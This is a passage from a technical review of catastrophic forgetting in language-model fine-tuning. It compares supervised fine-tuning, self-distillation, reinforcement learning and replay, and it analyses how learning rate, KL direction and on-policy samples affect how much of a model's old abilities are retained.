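The KL direction mattered as much as the source of the text. With reverse KL, GCD on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.0 on recent news and 55.7 on tool use, almost the same as SDFT. Training on correct answers therefore helped only when the loss also raised the probability of tokens to which the student gave low probability.

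Differences in retention are harder to attribute to the model's own samples. SDFT usually retained more than GCD, but it also learned less, and models that learn less tend to forget less. The two teachers also had different instructions. With a separate teacher and matched settings, Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the model's own samples in learning or retention. The evidence that these samples protect against forgetting is therefore weaker than SDFT's headline results suggest.

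### Learning from feedback

A self-teacher can also use feedback on the student's attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls this Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In one example, the model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this comment in the prompt, the teacher assigns lower probabilities to tokens in the original answer, mainly where the code sets the end of the range. The reward for each token is again the log-probability with the extra text minus the log-probability without it.

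SDPO needs a source of feedback, so it doesn't solve the problem of learning from demonstrations alone, but it tests the same kind of teacher. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and measured forgetting on four tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge:

| | Programming | Average on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
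| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, but the three methods' average scores on old tasks are within one point of each other, so the table is better evidence that SDPO learns well than that it preserves old abilities.

The ranking of the methods changed over a longer sequence of tasks. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and then code. The initial model scored 32.7 per cent on mathematics. After the first stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4 per cent and GRPO 44.7. By the end, SDPO had fallen back to 34.4 per cent on mathematics and scored 9.9 per cent on tool use, where the initial model had scored 48.9. GRPO finished above the initial model in every category. Both methods trained on the model's own answers throughout, so training on a model's own samples can't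 be enough to prevent forgetting.

Training can collapse when the teacher follows the student too closely. With an EMA rate of 5 per cent, SDPO's performance collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. The likely cause is a loop in which the student's quirks enter the teacher and return as training targets. GCD also collapses, which shows that the failure can occur without on-policy data. When Zhu and colleagues copied the student into the teacher after every update, tool-use accuracy fell to zero, although all the training text was fixed.

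Researchers disagree about the best remedy. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a slowly moving teacher worked better than a frozen one, while Thinking Machines found no clear difference. In single-task training on mathematics, Wang and colleagues copied the student into the teacher every ten steps and kept the teacher frozen in between. This raised the average over five benchmarks to 72.9, from 71.9 with a permanently frozen teacher.

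### A theory of sparse updates

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of reasoning, self-distillation can learn a series of tasks without forgetting, while SFT can't always. The paper represents reasoning as a walk through a network of states, such as the successive statements in a solution. States that express much the same thing form a cluster. Moves within a cluster are routine, and moves between clusters are the key steps. A walk solves the task if it ends in the right cluster.

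SFT trains on every move along a correct path. The self-teacher receives a hint $c$ that lists only the path's key steps, and Bayes' rule determines its predictions:

$$\pi(y \mid c, x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\chi(c \mid y, x)$$

The factor $\chi$ is larger for walks that follow the hint. Self-distillation changes only the key steps, because the update is zero at states where no hinted step begins. By the theorem, every correct key step from an old task stays at least as likely after training on later tasks.

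SFT gradually eliminates old paths that conflict with the new task. Suppose an old task has ten correct paths, each with probability 0.1, and four conflict with the new task. With enough training, SFT drives the probabilities of those four to zero, and the success rate on the old task falls from 1 to about 0.6.

The proof for self-distillation relies on two main assumptions:

- If two related tasks both need a key step from the same state, it is the same step. Tasks can conflict only over routine moves.
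- The initial model already makes the routine moves well and gives every key step a small but positive probability.

The first assumption nearly guarantees the absence of forgetting, because it allows conflicts only where self-distillation makes no updates. The model also has separate weights for the moves out of each state, whereas a neural network shares its weights, so changing one prediction can disturb many others. SFT restricted to the key steps would also leave the routine moves unchanged, so the protection against forgetting doesn't come from training on the model's own samples.

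Sparse updates also have drawbacks. Self-distillation keeps the initial model's errors in routine moves, whereas SFT can correct them. If the student almost never reaches some part of the network, it learns nothing about how to continue from there, even when its overall accuracy looks high.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. The self-distilled model learned probability and retained its algebra, while the model trained with SFT forgot much of its algebra. But here the hint changed the teacher's predictions only where the student had taken a wrong turn, and the researchers capped the change at 0.1 nats. SDFT's teacher is given a complete demonstration and has no such limit.

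## Own samples or a smaller learning rate: what reduces forgetting

Most of the evidence for on-policy training comes from comparisons that changed several things at once, often with settings chosen only for accuracy on the new task. In 2026, two groups repeated such comparisons and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, separately from the method.

Their results matter for three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model must train on its own samples to keep its old abilities, that doing so is enough to keep them, and, the weakest claim, that doing so helps.

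### Changing one factor at a time

Piskorz and colleagues studied distillation because it let them change which model generates the training text without changing anything else. Their main experiments used Llama 3 teachers with 8 billion parameters and students with 1 billion. They trained one teacher for each of three tasks (medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles with three numbers) and then froze it. The students trained on either the teacher's text or their own, with forward or reverse KL, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations for 150 updates with three random seeds and measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks.

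At the lower learning rate, the average score on old tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by between 11.2 and 14.0 points, whichever model had written the training text. On-policy students did not lose clearly less than the others at the higher rate, which is evidence that training on its own samples does not protect a student from forgetting. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than on-policy students in nearly every comparison at the same rate.

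When the students used forward KL, the lower learning rate barely reduced accuracy on the new tasks. The average was between 71 and 73 per cent for both rates and both sources of text. With reverse KL, the average ranged from 35 to 72 per cent.

The learning rate also affected how many of the model's weights stayed nearly unchanged, though on-policy training has a reputation for leaving most of them that way. At the lower rate, 85 to 90 per cent of the weights moved by less than one millionth, compared with 52 to 60 per cent at the higher rate. The researchers found the same pattern for forgetting and weight changes with a pair of Qwen2.5 models, with a KL estimate from sampled tokens, and without gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update).

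These experiments are the cleanest test of on-policy text so far, but they cover a narrow case. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they learned from a teacher's probabilities in every condition. The teachers came from the same model family, so their text was probably more like the students' own than a human expert's answers would be. The results show that training on its own text doesn't protect a student from forgetting when it learns from a teacher at a high learning rate, but they leave open what protects a model in reinforcement learning, where the signal only reweights answers the model already gives.

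### What the student's own text improved

Own samples did matter for learning with reverse KL. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, the pushes on the logit of a token $v$ are

$$\text{forward KL: } p(v) - q(v), \qquad \text{reverse KL: } q(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right].$$

The forward KL push on a logit always lies between −1 and 1, while the reverse KL push is unbounded. Suppose the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives the second token 0.01. Forward KL pushes the second token's logit down by 0.49, and reverse KL pushes it down by 1.15. If the teacher's probability for that token is one in a million instead, the pushes are 0.50 and 3.45. A few positions where the teacher's probabilities differ greatly from the student's can therefore dominate a reverse KL update, so a small change in the training text can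 change the update substantially.

Reverse KL barely raises the probability of very unlikely tokens, so it works mainly by suppressing the student's mistakes. This requires text in which the student makes those mistakes. Forward KL can also raise the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens, which works on text from either model.

To test this, the researchers generated text from blends of the two models' predictions, ranging from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. With forward KL, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80 per cent across the range. With reverse KL at the lower learning rate, accuracy was much higher on student-like text. At the higher rate, reverse KL was unstable and sometimes collapsed. Forgetting changed little across the range in either case.

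Training on their own samples also helped students with harder problems. The researchers trained students on three-number puzzles and tested them on four-number ones. Accuracy was 10 to 15 per cent higher after training on student-like text, with both KL directions, but the advantage didn't reliably last. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best students were those trained on the teacher's text, although they had started near zero. In a separate test with longer mathematical solutions, averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy at the lower learning rate, but each condition had only one run.

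In one further experiment, training on own samples did help preserve an old behaviour, answering in English, which a developer would probably want to keep. The researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students that trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly went on answering in English, while the others switched almost completely to Spanish. Those that kept using English probably did so because the teacher still predicts English words in the middle of an English answer. But own samples weren't enough by themselves, because students that combined them with forward KL switched to Spanish.

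### Tuning for gain and retention together

Joshi and colleagues asked the same question about learning from demonstrations, comparing SFT with SDFT mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their simplest example, two SFT runs on tool use ended 1.03 points apart on the new task, a difference of one question out of 97, but 9.27 points apart on the old tasks. The run that scored higher on tool use had a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, and the other had a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16. The IFEval score fell from 73.26 to 40.05 in the run with the higher learning rate and to 69.86 in the other.

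The researchers therefore chose the settings that maximised

$$U = \text{new-task gain} - \text{forgetting},$$

where forgetting is the average drop over nine old abilities, including code, mathematics and two kinds of safety behaviour. They call this retention-aware tuning. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT. SDFT had 42, because they also varied how fast its teacher follows the student. They chose on one set of questions and reported scores on another, except for tool use, where the test was too small to split.

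The third task was the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice test for new lawyers in the United States. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Method | New-task gain | Forgetting | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Science | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
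| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

On science and tool use, the results for SFT and SDFT are too close to tell which is better. When the researchers chose SFT's settings for science by new-task accuracy alone, the model gained 2.2 points more on the new task but lost 7.1 points more of its old ability. SDFT was less sensitive to this choice, but it still lost 3.2 points more of its old ability while gaining 1.3 points more on the new task.

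When the model was trained on the bar exam, SDFT was clearly better than SFT at preserving mathematics. The competition mathematics score fell by about 19 points after SFT and about 2 after SDFT. However, both methods lowered IFEval by about 23 points. It isn't clear why this task was harder for SFT. Many test questions reword training questions, so a high score partly reflects memorised answers, and memorising may need larger changes to the model.

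The criterion is a sensible default, but its equal weights are arbitrary. A point of forgetting is an average over nine abilities, so a model can lose nine points on refusing harmful requests and still break even by gaining one point on the new task. Joshi and colleagues also considered a fixed limit on forgetting, which suits a developer who knows how much loss is acceptable. With a limit of 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. With a limit of 2 points, the gap shrank to 1.3 points, with gains of 7.3 for SFT and 8.6 for SDFT.

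The main finding held for larger models. With Qwen2.5-14B, aggressive settings still caused severe forgetting, while gentler ones achieved similar gains with little or no forgetting. The finding also held when one model learned science and then tool use. Lowering the learning rate and batch size for the tool-use stage was enough for SFT to preserve the science score about as well as SDFT did.

### Reinforcement learning against retuned SFT

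Joshi and colleagues also reran part of *Retaining by Doing*, where reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than SFT. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, followed by the change in the average on old tasks:

| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
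| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared without any change to the demonstrations or the loss. On MMLU, the gentler settings also improved the gain. But GRPO still beat SFT on the joint criterion in three of the four rows, although its lead in the last row is less than a point. With the 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO forgot almost nothing, and on MMLU it also learned more than SFT. The researchers adjusted SFT's settings but not GRPO's, so the comparison, if anything, favours SFT.

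The learning rate behind the original results is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 8-billion-parameter model, but their released training script uses $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The higher rate is probably correct, because the rerun that used it lost 25.92 points on IFEval, close to the published 27.8, while a run at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with smaller batches lost only 1.60. GRPO used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the reruns, so the original comparison may have been between reinforcement learning and SFT with updates ten or twenty times as large.

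Some evidence points the other way. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT, but the models fell short of the target score even with more epochs. A badly chosen learning rate also can't easily explain the result in *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning retained more of the models' earlier abilities for the same gain on the new task across many settings. Joshi and colleagues didn't rerun that comparison.

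### Why smaller steps forget less

A model obviously forgets less if it barely trains, but that doesn't explain why small steps should cause less forgetting than large ones when both reach the same result on the new task.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, observed this on two specialised tasks, calculating clinical scores from patient notes and judging whether a product matches a shopping query. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ preserved much more general ability than larger rates did, usually with a similar score on the specialised task. They also derived a bound. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement in the model's loss on the new material and $\lambda$ the size of each step, measured as a change in the model's distribution. Under their assumptions,

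$$\text{increase in loss on general text} \;\leq\; k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. For a fixed improvement, smaller steps shrink the second term. The first term stays, so the bound never promises that forgetting will vanish. It is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that large steps must do harm.

A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of tokens in an answer to which the model gives a low probability. An answer with 100 such tokens would need steps a tenth the size of those for an answer with one. This fits the shopping task, where training on bare labels tolerated a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and training on labels with written reasoning did not. Lowering the learning rate is also related to giving unlikely tokens less weight, since both reduce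 the updates from those tokens.

Lin and colleagues propose such a method, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting. On the clinical task at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, averaged over three models, ordinary SFT scored 53.4 per cent on the new task and 69.2 on general tests, while their method scored 50.1 and 71.7. If the two scores are weighted equally, as in Joshi and colleagues' work, ordinary SFT is slightly ahead. The case for reweighting is stronger where a low learning rate isn't enough. Lin and colleagues report that a low rate sometimes left some forgetting and sometimes fell noticeably short on the new task.

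In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models of about 1 billion parameters on conversations at a range of learning rates, and compared them at the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. Their internal features had also rotated further from those of the initial model, as measured by the angle between the main directions of the activations before and after training.

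The explanation is that larger steps turn the features more for the same reduction in loss. Within a single update, the features turn in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly than the step size. To use invented figures, a small step might lower the loss by 0.010 and turn the features by 0.1 degrees. A step five times as large would turn them by 0.5 degrees but might lower the loss by only 0.030. Three small steps would achieve the same reduction while turning the features by only 0.3 degrees.

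Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training. This matches Zhu and colleagues' finding that clipping in Proximal SFT didn't repair the damage from an ordinary SFT warm-up.

How quickly the returns diminish depends on the starting model. Rofin and colleagues relate it to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around the model's weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and sharpness rose as the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning increased suddenly when the pretraining rate began to fall. The evidence is mostly correlational, but it would help explain why no single learning rate is safe for every model. Lin and colleagues count $5 \times 10^{-6}$ as relatively large, while Joshi and colleagues' best SFT run on science used $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

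Rofin and colleagues measured loss on the training data rather than performance on new examples, so models with equal loss in their experiments may still differ in skill.

### The price of a low rate

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same loss. Lower rates preserved more English, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps and preserved no more English.

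This rule, that the learning rate times the number of updates stays constant, roughly explains why the lower rate failed for Chen and colleagues. They cut the rate to a tenth and trained for five times as long, so the product was half that of their default run. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Joshi and colleagues cut the rate to a fifth but also cut the batch size from 128 to 16. This gave eight times as many updates per pass, so the product was 1.6 times the original. In the one row of the table where the lower-rate run clearly learned less, the 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval, the product was 0.4 times the original. The rule comes from tiny models and may not carry over exactly, and the two groups trained on different answers, but the figures fit it well. A developer who lowers the learning rate should therefore expect to need more updates, and smaller batches provide them without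 more passes through the data.

Marek and colleagues also found a way to avoid this drawback. Before fine-tuning, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate text from only a start-of-document marker. During fine-tuning, they penalized the KL divergence between the frozen copy and the current model on that text. This is a form of replay, or training on old material alongside the new. With replay, models could train at a high learning rate, reach the target quickly and still forget little.

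In their one experiment at a more realistic size, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary SFT lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty almost entirely prevented this drop.

Unlike on-policy training, self-generated replay uses samples that come from a frozen copy of the model and are unrelated to the new task. The model still learns that task from fixed demonstrations. The replayed text doesn't have to be the model's own, since the penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining data. Training on that data with the ordinary SFT loss instead made forgetting worse, presumably because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text rather than just keep its predictions on it.

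The replay results suggest that a small learning rate indirectly limits changes in the model's behavior on old material. A penalty can limit those changes directly if it is applied to text resembling that material. This agrees with *OPDArena*, where movement outside the new task tracked forgetting better than movement on it.

Replay can fail to prevent forgetting when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it little room to learn more, and learning Spanish made its English worse at every penalty setting they tried. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. Limited capacity might be one reason the 1-billion-parameter Llama kept forgetting a little under SFT at gentle settings, but no experiment has tested this.

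### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Ordinary SFT made large gains with at most about three points of forgetting on the science and tool-use tasks with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and on MMLU with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so own samples aren't necessary in those cases. Whether they are necessary for the bar exam is still an open question. No SFT run in the sweep gained much there within a three-point limit on forgetting, whereas SDFT did. But SDFT combines own samples with soft targets and a teacher close to the student, and nobody has tested which of these made the difference on that exam.

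Training on a model's own samples does not by itself prevent forgetting. On-policy students lost more than 11 points at the higher learning rate in the distillation experiments, and SDFT lost more than 12 points at high enough rates on all three of Joshi and colleagues' tasks. Reinforcement learning has a better record, but this may be partly because it usually changes the model less. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning in every layer. It suggests that this is why SFT overwrites what reinforcement learning has taught, and that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates.

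The evidence partly supports the claim that training on a model's own samples makes retention easier. In Joshi and colleagues' sweeps, SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting than SFT did, and it did less damage beyond that range. Chen and colleagues also found little forgetting with Iterative-SFT, which they ran with new answers from the model in each epoch, although fresh text of any kind might have helped. In distillation from a separate teacher, own samples gave no such margin for error in the learning rate. Own samples seem to help when the training signal stays close to what the model already does, as is usually the case with a reward for correct answers or a self-teacher.

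That margin has practical value because a developer can't detect forgetting from results on the new task. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and the size of the weight changes, but neither distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from the others, so the developer has to test old abilities. Three tests (MMLU, competition mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A simple search found good settings with four runs instead of 21, although on the bar exam it ended 2.7 points below the best $U$. SDFT needs the same tests, and Joshi and colleagues estimate that its training takes about 1.9 times as much compute.

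Severe forgetting remains common in published work. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. Testing would catch a loss that large, but only in the abilities tested. The nine abilities in Joshi and colleagues' suite mostly rose and fell together, which is some reassurance about untested abilities.
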